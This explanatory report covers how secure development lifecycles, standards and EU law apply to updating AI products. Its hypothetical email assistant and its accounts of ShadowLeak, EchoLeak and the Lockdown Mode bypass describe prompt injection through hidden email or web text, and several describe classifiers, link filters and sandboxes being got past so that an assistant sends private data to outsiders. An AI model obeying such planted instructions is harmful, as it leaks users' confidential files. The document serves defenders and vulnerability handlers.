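# Secure development lifecycles for AI products: turning new threat intelligence into routine updates

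## What a secure development lifecycle is, and what AI adds to it

A secure development lifecycle is a set of security tasks that a company builds into every stage of making and maintaining a software product, from design to repairs after release. Engineers learn common kinds of attack, work out how someone might misuse the product they are planning, scan its code for errors, and keep fixing weaknesses found once customers are using it. The best-known version is Microsoft's, which the company has required its product teams to follow since 2004.

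Companies now also use secure development lifecycles for products that contain machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. These products still contain a good deal of ordinary code, which has ordinary vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a condition or behaviour that lets someone break the product's security policy, for instance by reading someone else's file. The model has its own vulnerabilities, and some of the lifecycle's usual practices are poorly suited to them. For both kinds, the process depends on threat intelligence, which is information about attacks, attackers and weaknesses that a product's makers can act on.

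### The seven stages

Microsoft currently divides its lifecycle into training, requirements, design, implementation, verification, release and response.

Training comes before work on any particular product. Every employee takes a security course on joining and a refresher each year, and developers take further courses for their role. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), Microsoft's early account of the process, explains that the refresher is needed every year because attacks change and even a fully competent engineer falls behind. Its example is the integer overflow, an arithmetic error that had become a far more important source of vulnerabilities within four years.

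In the requirements stage, the team writes down what the product must protect, given the data it will handle, known threats, relevant regulations and lessons from earlier incidents. In the design stage, it draws up a threat model, which lists what is worth protecting, how someone could reach it, the likely harm and the countermeasures. Lipner and Howard reported that Microsoft's central security team ranked threat modelling above every other part of the process. They acknowledged that this was the team's opinion, which bug counts could not test because a flaw prevented by good design is never counted. They also told designers to assume that some flaws would survive, and therefore to give software the fewest privileges it could work with and leave little-used features switched off.

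In the implementation stage, developers write the code. They use static analysis tools, which scan source code for known kinds of error, and fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. In the verification stage, a second engineer reviews the code, and automated checks look for problems such as passwords left in the source or outdated open-source components.

Originally, a product had to pass a Final Security Review before release. The central security team did this review two to six months before the software was complete and checked, among other things, whether the product would withstand vulnerabilities recently reported in similar software. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the product team had to fix them and also return to the stage that should have caught them. Microsoft now also releases each new version to widening groups, which it calls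 rings: the team that built it, then all employees, then customers who have opted for early versions, then everyone else.

The response stage covers the product's life after release. Lipner and Howard did not expect any development method to produce flawless software, and they added that even a flawless product would become vulnerable once somebody invented a new attack. When someone outside the company reports a problem, the company has to repair the product and ask why its own process missed the problem. It may then add a rule to a scanning tool, change the training course or review a whole subsystem.

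Microsoft adopted a secure development lifecycle under pressure from malicious software, which spread around 2000 as home computers and internet connections quickly became more common. According to its own timeline, the company launched its Trustworthy Computing initiative in January 2002. That spring, several teams, including the one building Windows Server 2003, held "security pushes" of training, code review and testing. The pushes squeezed work that belonged throughout development into a short period, so Microsoft set out to make that work routine. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Steve Lipner dates the launch of the resulting process to July 2004. Lipner and Howard described it publicly at a conference that December. A detailed 78-page version went online later, between 2006 and 2008 according to the timeline.

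A review several months before release suits a product that ships once a year. By March 2024, Microsoft was shipping some services daily or several times a day and had moved to "continuous SDL", in which automated tools measure security throughout development and keep evidence that a team has met each requirement. The company also changes the requirements, and in 2023 it introduced six, retired six and made major changes to 19.

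### An ordinary repair

Suppose a researcher finds that an overlong file name makes a program write past the end of the memory reserved for the name. This is a buffer overrun, one of the oldest kinds of software flaw. The researcher reports it privately and keeps the details from the public until a fix is ready, a practice the industry calls coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

Fixing a reported flaw takes longer than outsiders tend to expect, and Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Security Update* (2022) is largely an explanation for customers who ask why. Staff first investigate the report and match it to the code. They then rate the flaw's severity from critical to low, on a scale that Microsoft (2018) calls the bug bar. Next they do variant analysis, searching for the same mistake elsewhere and for other ways of reaching it. *Analysis and Remediation*, guidance from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie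 Mellon University that coordinates such reports, gives a good reason for this search. CERT/CC staff have found the same flaw in several products because one developer had copied the faulty code into each.

Engineers then write the patch, a change that removes the vulnerability, and test it for side effects. Some outside partners try it on real systems. Other staff prepare the public notice, which includes the vulnerability's CVE identifier, its number in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Most patches for installed products go out on the second Tuesday of the month, though Microsoft can release an urgent one sooner. Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025) explains that the company repairs services on its own servers itself, so customers don't have to do anything.

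With installed software, the customer is responsible for the last step, applying the patch. In *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) say that a careful customer checks that the patch is authentic, tries it on a test system, installs it, restarts whatever needs restarting, confirms that it took effect, and keeps checking that nobody has undone it. Hurrying risks an outage, but waiting lengthens the exposure window, the time between attackers learning of a vulnerability and users being safe from it.

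Sometimes no patch is ready, and the maker instead offers a mitigation, a change that makes a vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. For the overlong file name, the patch adds a few lines of code to check its length. A mitigation might be advice to switch off the feature that accepts files from strangers. CERT/CC regards such advice as a stopgap at best and prefers a full fix in nearly all cases. Souppaya and Scarfone use the word "mitigate" more loosely, to include patching, but they agree on the substance, writing that only a patch, update or upgrade can eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing any of the software's functions.

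### The parts of an AI product

A hypothetical email assistant for companies reads a user's incoming mail, searches the company's files for relevant material and drafts replies. It may send routine replies without asking. The firm that sells the assistant rents access to a language model that runs on another company's servers, rather than training its own.

That makes three organisations: the model supplier, which trained the model; the product maker, which built the assistant; and the customer, whose staff use it. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) distinguish the same three parties, under slightly different names, in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They expect the parties to share responsibility for security and suggest a written agreement on who does which task.

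When a user asks for help with the morning's email, the assistant's code assembles one long text from the product maker's standing instructions, the user's request, the emails and any passages found in the company's files. The code sends this to the supplier's model, which returns text that may be a draft or a request to use a tool, such as a file search. If it is a tool request, the code carries it out. An attacker could target any of these parts, and somebody has to keep each of them up to date.

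| Part | What it does in the email assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Fetches mail, assembles the model's input, carries out tool requests | Product maker |
| Libraries | Supply ready-made functions, such as opening attachments | Outside developers write them; the product maker chooses the versions |
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's behaviour | Model supplier |
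| Training data | The material from which training derived the weights | Model supplier, though strangers wrote much of it |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that precede every request | Product maker |
| Filters | Separate programs or models that screen what goes into or comes out of the main model | Model supplier for some, product maker for others |
| Search index | Makes the company's files searchable | Product maker builds it; the customer decides which files go in |
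| Tool permissions | Set what the assistant may do: search, draft, send | Product maker sets the limits; the customer may be able to tighten them |

Other products divide control differently. For instance, a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines holds the weights itself and can retrain them.

Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, divide the lifecycle much more finely, into 32 stages across four layers: data, model, distribution and application. A new stage begins wherever the possible attackers, or what an attacker can reach, change. For example, an outsider can plant misleading text on public web pages that a supplier later collects for training, a worker paid to label the supplier's data can corrupt the labels, and the maintainer of a library can slip something harmful into an update. The stages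 are based on earlier literature and the paper contains no new measurements, so it shows where attacks could happen but not how often they do.

It observes that the organisation deploying a system usually cannot see the decisions that others made upstream. In the case of the email assistant, the product maker does not know in detail what the model learned from, and the supplier may not know that its model can now reach a company's contracts and payroll files.

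### A report about the email assistant

A security researcher now writes to the product maker. The researcher had sent a test user an email containing text that was invisible to the reader but that the assistant's code passed to the model with the rest of the message. The assistant then searched the company's files and sent some of their contents to an outside address.

This is prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Batzolis and colleagues list prompt injectors among a system's end users, as people who abuse their valid credentials. But the researcher's test needed no account with the product, so anyone who can email the company is a potential attacker.

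In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against comparing the two attacks despite their similar names. In SQL injection, the older attack, someone types a database command into, say, a web form and the database executes it. Database engines treat commands and data differently, so programmers could cure SQL injection by sending the two separately, which makes the engine handle anything a stranger types as data. A language model has no such division. It receives the product maker's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and predicts the next token. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score job applications, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the system to approve it.

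David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. This argument rests on how current models work, so a different design could overturn it. Researchers are also training models to prioritize the proper instructions and marking untrusted text so that models can treat it differently, but these methods add a distinction between the two that isn't built into the technology. If David C is right, the usual preference for patches is of little use here, and what CERT/CC regards as a stopgap becomes permanent.

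The product maker's engineers may also have trouble confirming the report, because a model's output can vary between runs. The software usually picks each next token partly at random from the likely candidates. Microsoft, which is extending its lifecycle to AI, lists such unpredictable outputs among the reasons that older security methods fall short. The same file name will usually set off the buffer overrun again, but the hidden text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 in 20 chance of success. An engineer who tries the hidden text ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. For the same reason, ten clean runs after a fix would prove very little. Testers therefore use an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that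 achieve their aim.

Engineers would normally isolate the fault next, but here there is no faulty line of code to find. The file search returned documents that the user had every right to see, and the mail function sent a message as its programmers intended. The failure happened inside the model, whose weights are a very large collection of numbers that no programmer wrote. Booth and colleagues note that some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly. They separate the source code that defines and builds a model, which ordinary secure practice covers well, from the final weights, which exist only after training and whose origins are hard to trace in full. Engineers also can't search the weights for other copies of the mistake, as variant analysis requires. Retraining can make the behaviour rarer, but it changes many numbers at once and may cause a regression, in which something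 unrelated stops working.

The product maker could not retrain this model anyway. CERT/CC describes a similar situation in ordinary software, where a company traces a bug in its product to somebody else's library and has to coordinate a fix with the library's maker. The email assistant's maker can likewise report the problem to the model supplier. While it waits, it can change its own code, system prompt, filters and search index, or take away the assistant's permission to send mail. The customer can remove sensitive files from the index or switch the assistant off.

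## What standards and laws require of AI product updates

Five documents can help judge how well the email assistant's maker handles the researcher's report. Four are voluntary for most companies. The fifth, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), has required manufacturers to report some attacks within 24 hours since September 2026. None specifies how many days a company has to fix a model's behaviour.

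### Who has to follow them

Booth and colleagues wrote their July 2024 guidance for suppliers, product makers and customers. It is voluntary for private companies. It adds AI-specific advice to version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general list of secure practices, and rates each task as high, medium or low priority. Booth and colleagues call it a starting point, not a checklist, and expect companies to drop items that don't suit them. A company can therefore say it follows the guidance while skipping much of it, so customers have reason to ask which tasks it left out.

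*Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) is also voluntary. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with partners in 16 other countries. It is mainly for companies that build products, such as the email assistant, on hosted models.

The European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a formal European standard on 8 December 2025. It gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. A company has to meet the standard only if a law or contract requires it. The standard is easier to check against than the other guidance because it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a companion document covers how to assess whether a system conforms.

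Microsoft announced an extension of its own lifecycle, "SDL for AI", in February 2026. It applies to Microsoft's teams, though the company encourages others to do something similar. The announcement lists six "pillars": research, policy, standards, enablement (tools and training for engineers), collaboration between disciplines, and continuous improvement. These mostly describe how Microsoft organises the work. The technical content is in six areas:

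- threat modelling for AI
- observability, meaning records that show what a running system did
- protection of data that AI systems hold in memory
- identities and access rights for AI agents
- publishing models
- shutting systems down safely

Microsoft promised practical guidance on all six areas "in the coming months". It has since published an article on observability, which refers back to the announcement, and one on threat modelling, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*. The announcement gives only one line each to publishing and shutdown, the areas closest to shipping and withdrawing an update. It also contains no measurements, such as how many vulnerabilities the new practices caught or how quickly teams fixed them, so it is evidence of what Microsoft intends but not of how well the practices work.

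The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", roughly hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including those on updates, apply from 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The European Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026.

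How much of an AI product the Act covers depends on where the model runs. If the email assistant is a program that customers install, the Act covers the program and any remote processing it needs that the manufacturer designed or commissioned. It excludes cloud services that others designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. A general-purpose model rented from a supplier seems to be excluded, even though the weakness is in the model, but the manufacturer would still be responsible for its own product. An assistant that exists only as an online service would probably fall under Directive 2022/2555 instead, which covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers. A developer that releases a model as free and open-source software for others to build into products has no manufacturer's duties under the Act unless it makes money from the model.

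An update can change a company's role under the EU's AI Act. ETSI notes that a company running an AI system can be a "deployer" under the Act, but can also be a "provider" if it changes the system.

### Learning of attacks and reporting them

Booth and colleagues give high priority to collecting information from customers, users and public sources about possible vulnerabilities, including those in other companies' components, and to investigating every credible report (task RV.1.1). For AI, they recommend monitoring vulnerability and incident databases for problems with models and the libraries used to build them. They also recommend logging and analysing all model inputs and outputs, and telling product makers and customers how to report problems. They don't name any databases or suggest how often to check them. The CVE Program has its own rules on what belongs in its catalogue.

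A database could alert the email assistant's maker to a faulty library for opening attachments. But an attack that relies on hidden text in one email may never appear in a database, and the maker's best chance of noticing it is in the product's own logs.

Microsoft's article on observability describes a very similar case, except that the hidden instructions come from a web page, which one AI agent fetches and passes to another that handles email. Ordinary monitoring misses the attack because it tracks errors, delays and crashes, and the attack causes none. Microsoft recommends recording what went into each request, where each piece came from, whether the system treated it as trusted, which tools the model used and what permissions it had. An investigator could then find where the model stopped following the user's instructions and started following the attacker's. Microsoft proposes making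 this a condition of release and says a product may not be ready if its team can't reconstruct what an agent did.

Such records would hold a lot of customers' private mail, and Microsoft acknowledges that companies have to weigh investigators' needs against privacy and limits on data retention. ETSI asks for less, requiring whoever runs the system to log system and user actions but only recommending that they analyse the logs.

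The quality of a company's logs also affects what it must report by law. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability once it becomes aware that someone is actively exploiting it. The European Union explains this as a case where the manufacturer establishes that a malicious actor has used a flaw in its product to cause a security breach. It exempts vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing, so the researcher's report about the email assistant does not trigger this duty, although the maker may notify the authorities voluntarily.

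If the logs then show that a criminal has used the same trick to take a customer's files, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Within 72 hours, it must send a fuller notification covering the general nature of the flaw and the attack, what it has done about them and what users can do. It must also inform the affected users. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the update channel. A maker with poor logs might never establish that an attack took place, and so might never have to report one.

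Reports go through a single online platform. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that one submission reaches the agency and the national response teams in every member state where the product is available. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported in mid-September that the platform was live. Spreading details of an unfixed vulnerability is risky, so the team that first receives a report may delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances. This exception works better when a patch is a week away than when there may never be one.

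A final report is due no later than 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure is available". This requirement sets no deadline for the fix itself. Because a mitigating measure is enough, if the email assistant's maker stops the assistant from sending mail without approval, that change would probably start the 14-day period, even if the supplier needs many more months to improve the model.

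### Dealing with weaknesses that have no patch

Principle 11 of the ETSI standard requires developers to provide security updates and patches "where possible" and to notify system operators, who must deliver them to users. In ETSI's terms, a developer creates or adapts a model or system, and an operator deploys and maintains it. The model supplier is a developer, and the email assistant's maker is probably both a developer and an operator.

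The words "where possible" are a sensible concession if David C is right that current models can't be made fully safe from prompt injection. They also create a loophole, because ETSI does not define "possible". It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as possible when the supplier could do it but decides that the cost is too high.

ETSI narrows the loophole by also requiring developers to have "mechanisms and contingency plans" for reducing risks, particularly where they can't provide an update. The email assistant's maker, for example, might commit to holding every outgoing message for the user's approval as soon as it confirms an attack, whatever the supplier does. A developer that can't resolve a threat must also tell operators, who must tell users. ETSI recommends that this warning describe the risk, its possible impact and what users should do.

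NCSC and CISA had taken much the same position in 2023. They wanted providers to explain which risks their users were accepting and how to use the component securely. They put this responsibility on providers because users usually lack the expertise or can't see enough of the system to judge the risks themselves.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may create more difficulty, because it requires manufacturers to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" that might affect security. Read literally, this requirement is hard to meet for any product that passes untrusted text to a language model, since prompt injection is both known and exploitable. A manufacturer can argue in its risk assessment that a requirement is incompatible with the nature of the product, but it must then address the risk another way, such as by limiting the product to trusted environments or informing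 users. It isn't clear whether regulators will accept this argument for prompt injection once the Act's main duties apply in December 2027.

According to Sorena's *Security updates vs functionality updates*, an unofficial summary, the Commission's published FAQ allows workarounds, configuration advice and other mitigations instead of patches, depending on the risk. If so, removing the assistant's permission to send mail could count as a proper response.

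In their high-priority task on responding to vulnerabilities (RV.2.2), Booth and colleagues recommend considering the time and money needed to rebuild a model. An engineer may be able to write an ordinary patch in an afternoon, but changing a model's behaviour can require another round of training and testing. A company that ignores this difference may promise a model fix it can't deliver in time, when changing the surrounding code would have protected users sooner.

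The same task recommends setting criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to roll back to an earlier version. It also advises companies to consider being ready to stop using a model at any time and carry on by other means. Rollback is most useful when an update caused the problem. It would do little for the email assistant if the earlier version also follows hidden instructions, so the maker needs criteria for stopping as well.

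To roll back an update, a company must also have kept the earlier version. Booth and colleagues list archiving each release as a separate task, PS.3.1, and rate it low priority. They intend their priority ratings only as a first suggestion, and a company that plans to rely on rollback should rank archiving higher.

The guidance is least detailed on finding related flaws. NIST's general framework includes searching a product for similar vulnerabilities and fixing them before anyone reports them. The AI guidance adds nothing for this task, although the usual search doesn't work on a model's weights. According to that guidance, going back to review the training data can help identify some root causes, but this doesn't directly help a product maker that has never seen the data.

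### Testing after a change

Booth and colleagues give high priority to testing models for vulnerabilities and recommend repeating the tests when a company retrains a model or adds new data sources (PW.8.2). This covers the most obvious changes but does not mention a new system prompt, a different filter or an extra tool, any of which could make the email assistant easier or harder to attack without any change to the model's weights.

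NCSC and CISA note that changes to "data, models or prompts" can alter a system's behaviour, and they want companies to test updates for this and treat major ones like new versions. ETSI similarly recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model, with a new round of security testing and evaluation. This is meant to stop companies from relying on old results, since a model that resisted an attack in March may not resist it after retraining in June, even if the supplier retrained it for an unrelated reason.

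The ETSI standard only recommends treating a major update as a new model, but it requires developers to test every model, application and system they release. Developers and operators must also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so the email assistant's maker could not rely on the supplier's results alone.

Neither document defines a major update, so a company that decides for itself what is major can avoid a lot of testing without breaking any rule. If the email assistant's maker adds a sentence to the system prompt asking for shorter replies, that seemingly trivial change might weaken another instruction about when to ask the user for permission.

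The Cyber Resilience Act has a comparable threshold. Orrick notes that a "substantial modification" to a product may trigger compliance obligations. Manufacturers feared that fixing a flaw could therefore create more paperwork, which would discourage fixes. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomed the July guidance partly because it reduces the risk of disproportionate burdens from routine security fixes. Updating a faulty library is routine. Replacing the model for security reasons is harder to classify because it can change everything the assistant does.

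### Delivering the update

The NIST guidance covers building, training and evaluating models and integrating them into other software. Like the general framework it extends, it excludes deploying and operating AI systems. Booth and colleagues do touch on operation by recommending that developers monitor a model's inputs and outputs and be ready to switch it off. But a product maker could follow every recommendation and still have no plan for getting a repaired assistant to its customers. The guidance does not cover which customers should receive an update first, how much warning they need, or who watches for problems afterwards, so readers need the other documents to assess those steps.

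NCSC and CISA want every product to have automatic updates by default. They also want companies to help users evaluate changes to a model, for example by offering previews and versioned APIs. An API is the interface through which a product maker's code calls the model, and versioning lets the maker choose when to move to a new model. These aims are in tension because automatic updates shorten the exposure window, while a product maker that stays on an old model to finish its tests remains exposed for longer.

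Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, consumer products should generally update automatically, with a way for users to turn this off. The Act exempts products intended mainly as components of other products, and those for professional networks where an automatic update could disrupt operations. An email assistant for companies might qualify for the second exemption. Even when a product is exempt, the manufacturer must tell users about vulnerabilities and make security updates available without delay.

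ETSI requires operators to tell users before updating a model, with no exception for emergencies. A company could presumably comply by giving very short notice, but it would have to decide how much to reveal before the fix was in place.

The Act will also require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter, and to provide security updates free of charge. The European Union recognises that some subscription software goes out of use when the subscription ends, which may allow a shorter period for an assistant sold by subscription. Otherwise, the manufacturer could be committing to five years of support for a product whose model it doesn't control.

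According to Prighter's unofficial copy of the law, a manufacturer may provide security updates for only the latest version of a product if users can move to that version free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware or software. With AI products, the main cost of moving may be checking that the new model still does the job, and it is unclear whether this counts as a cost of adapting hardware or software.

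The hardest requirement for AI products is the European Union's rule that manufacturers provide security updates separately from updates to a product's functions "where technically feasible". The EU doesn't want users to have to install new features just to stay secure. A manufacturer can easily separate the patch for a bug triggered by an overlong file name, for example, because the patch only adds a length check.

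Weights can't be divided up in the same way. If the supplier retrains its model to ignore hidden instructions more often, no part of the new weights contains only the security fix, because the same numbers also determine how the model drafts replies and summarises contracts. The supplier can choose not to add new abilities in the same round of training, but it can't rule out regressions. If it has already spent months improving the model in other ways, offering a security-only version means it must train, test and run a second model alongside the improved one.

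The customer would then have to accept other changes to get the protection, which is what the rule is meant to prevent. The words "where technically feasible" may excuse the supplier, but less so for application code, filters and tool permissions, which a company can usually update without changing the weights. Product makers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to put security fixes in those parts when they can.

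### What the documents leave open

The table compares the five documents task by task. None of them sets a deadline for fixing a model's behaviour, a maximum acceptable attack success rate, or a minimum number of test attempts. Two companies could both say they had retested a model after an update, even if one made ten attempts and the other made ten thousand.

| Task | Booth and colleagues | NCSC and CISA | ETSI | Microsoft | European Union |
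|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Applies to Microsoft's own teams | Law; most duties from December 2027 |
| Watch for attacks | Monitor databases, inputs and outputs | Monitor inputs and behaviour | Must log actions; should analyse logs | Record enough to reconstruct what an agent did | Report exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours of becoming aware |
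| Retest after a change | After retraining or adding data sources | Treat major updates like new versions | Must test every release; should treat major updates as new versions | No specific rule | General testing duties |
| Prepare to stop or roll back | Set criteria in advance | Be able to restore a known good state | Must have a tested recovery plan | Shutdown is one of six areas | Withdraw or recall non-compliant products where appropriate |
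| Handle threats that have no patch | Be ready to carry on without the model | Tell users what risks they are accepting | Must have contingency plans and warn users | No specific rule | Reduce the risk by other means |
| Separate security updates from new features | No specific rule | Use modular updates | No specific rule | No specific rule | Where technically feasible |
| Deadline for fixing model behaviour | None | None | None | None | No fixed number of days |
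| Highest acceptable attack success rate | None | None | None | None | None |

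## Collecting threat reports and deciding which need action

The email assistant's maker learned of its problem only because a researcher wrote in. It has to watch outside sources to hear about other attacks, then work out which reports concern its product and which of those can wait. People now use AI to search software for vulnerabilities, so there are many more reports than a year or two ago, and a lot of them are wrong.

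### Where reports come from

Most companies start with the CVE catalogue. More than 500 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can assign identifiers, and the catalogue held about 327,000 records in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). If the library that opens the assistant's attachments has a buffer overrun, its CVE record will normally list the affected versions, and the assistant's maker can update the library.

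The catalogue covers AI services much less well. OpenAI (2025) assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in its own products, but generally only in software it distributes. Its policy leaves out most problems on its own servers, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its content rules. Leaving out server problems makes some sense, since customers can't install a fix on OpenAI's servers. But a company whose product calls those servers might still want to know that data could have leaked in March, so it can check that month's logs.

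Even when a record exists, a customer's scanning tools may not cover it. The security company Expel counted 50 CVE identifiers associated with Anthropic's Claude and found that scanning tools covered 44 per cent of them (*The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*).

MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies and countermeasures. MITRE, the US non-profit that also runs the CVE Program, now updates it every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a recent phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The same project produced a filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones and the first ATLAS rapid-response report, a format for analysing a major incident without waiting for the usual research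 cycle. The email assistant's maker could use ATLAS to improve its threat model and its tests. But ATLAS doesn't list which versions of products are vulnerable, so the maker would still have to find out whether a technique works on the assistant.

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for valid reports, bring in tested findings about one product. GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, learned through its bounty programme that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, as GCVE's *CWE 1427* records. However, researchers concentrate on what a company pays for. A company that sends reports of security flaws to one team and reports of bad model behaviour to another may also lose reports that involve both.

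Incident databases collect cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. They show what goes wrong in practice, but an entry may not have enough technical detail for an engineer to reproduce the attack, and attacks that nobody noticed are missing. Model suppliers also publish reports on customers who misused their models. These reports draw on account activity that only the supplier can see, but the supplier chooses what to publish, and it can't see what criminals do with a downloaded model on their own computers.

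For attacks on the email assistant itself, the best source is still the product's logs, provided that whoever runs the servers keeps them. In a 2025 demonstration called ShadowLeak, a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, connected to a Gmail account, find sensitive messages and send their contents out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's browser and network monitoring could not have detected this. If the email assistant runs on its maker's servers, its customers can't see data leaving this way either and depend on the maker to watch for it.

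### Matching a report to part of the product

The maker next has to find out which part of the product a report concerns. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, makes this quicker for libraries, but only if everyone uses the same names. At the CVE Program's July 2026 public forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers lead to false alarms that staff have to clear by hand, according to the published notes (CVE Program, 2026).

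An AI product's list of components should also name the exact model. According to a November 2026 record, a flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon coding tool, could have let an attacker run commands in a user's hosted development environment, but only when the tool was used with particular models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The record is listed under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the prompt-injection entry in CWE, a companion catalogue of weakness types. The same entry lists a flaw in an IBM operating system that has no obvious connection to language models, so a maker that relied on category labels alone would waste some time.

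Reports that mention prompt injection can be especially misleading because the part that needs fixing may be somewhere else. Three recent cases involved quite different parts.

Drupal's 2 September advisory, *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), concerns an add-on that gives websites a chatbot. The add-on did not properly clean the chatbot's output before displaying it, which could let an attacker run a script in somebody else's browser. This is cross-site scripting, an old and well-understood flaw in application code. The attacker needed a prompt injection to exploit it, but the maintainers could fix it with an ordinary patch that worked regardless of the model's output.

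Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting, introduced in June 2026, that limits outgoing network requests so that a prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how the security company Check Point got around it. ChatGPT can preview web pages inside a conversation using a sandbox, a walled-off area that should have no access to anything else. The sandbox mishandled pop-up windows, which an attacker could use to steal chats. The flaw was again in application code, and OpenAI fixed it on 18 September. Another company found a separate flaw in the same preview feature that allowed account takeover, so variant analysis is still worthwhile for these components.

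EchoLeak is much harder to assign to one component. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, send confidential material to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe a chain of failures in which the attack got past both Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier and a safeguard that removes links. The model had also followed a stranger's instructions, and the product had given it private files and a way to send data out. The flaw therefore lay in the weights, filters, application code and permissions together. Microsoft could block this attack by fixing any one of these failures, but that would not stop the model from following another stranger's instructions.

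Aim told Microsoft about the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

The report about the email assistant closely resembles EchoLeak. The assistant's maker can't leave the problem entirely to the model supplier, because several steps in the attack depend on parts of the product that the maker controls.

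### A thought experiment about CVE identifiers

The CVE identifiers for the Drupal flaw and EchoLeak each belong to a product. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if a CVE identifier were assigned to the machine learning itself. Spring and most of the other authors worked in vulnerability handling or machine learning at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC.

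Spring and colleagues tried the idea at two levels, following a hypothetical identifier at each level through the six steps of vulnerability management. One identifier goes to gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training. Attackers can craft inputs that classifiers trained this way will misclassify. The other identifier goes to two specific trained models, both widely used object detectors. Other researchers had printed a pattern on a T-shirt that stopped such detectors from noticing the wearer.

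The discovery of vulnerabilities would change least, because the academics who had published more than 1,900 papers on attacks of this kind since 2014 would start to count as vulnerability researchers. But every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every machine-learning system on the market would have an open vulnerability identifier.

Staff who receive threat reports have to rank them. The standard severity score assumes a reasonable worst case, which is hard to define for an algorithm that might be steering a car. Gradient descent scored 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues suspected that this reflected the scoring system more than gradient descent itself. They expected most trained models, which far outnumber algorithms, to score above 9.0 as well.

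During analysis, staff look for a cause and a countermeasure. Nobody knew how to remove the cause in either case, but it was easier to find countermeasures for a particular model and attack. The owner of a detector could counter the T-shirt by requiring people to wear uniforms, or by switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed pattern. There was only general advice for gradient descent.

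Coordination means telling the people who need to act, but no company owns gradient descent, and nobody has a list of the products that use it or that contain a given model. Spring and colleagues also worried that researchers might stop sharing their models if an identifier seemed to discredit their work.

Disclosure would bring two professions into conflict. Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, while machine-learning researchers tend to publish without warning anybody.

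In the response step, an operator normally scans for affected products and installs the fix. A scanner probably couldn't detect which algorithm was used to train a product's model, and there would be no fix to install. Owners might know exactly which of their systems were vulnerable but be able to do little except limit what those systems could reach or accept the risk.

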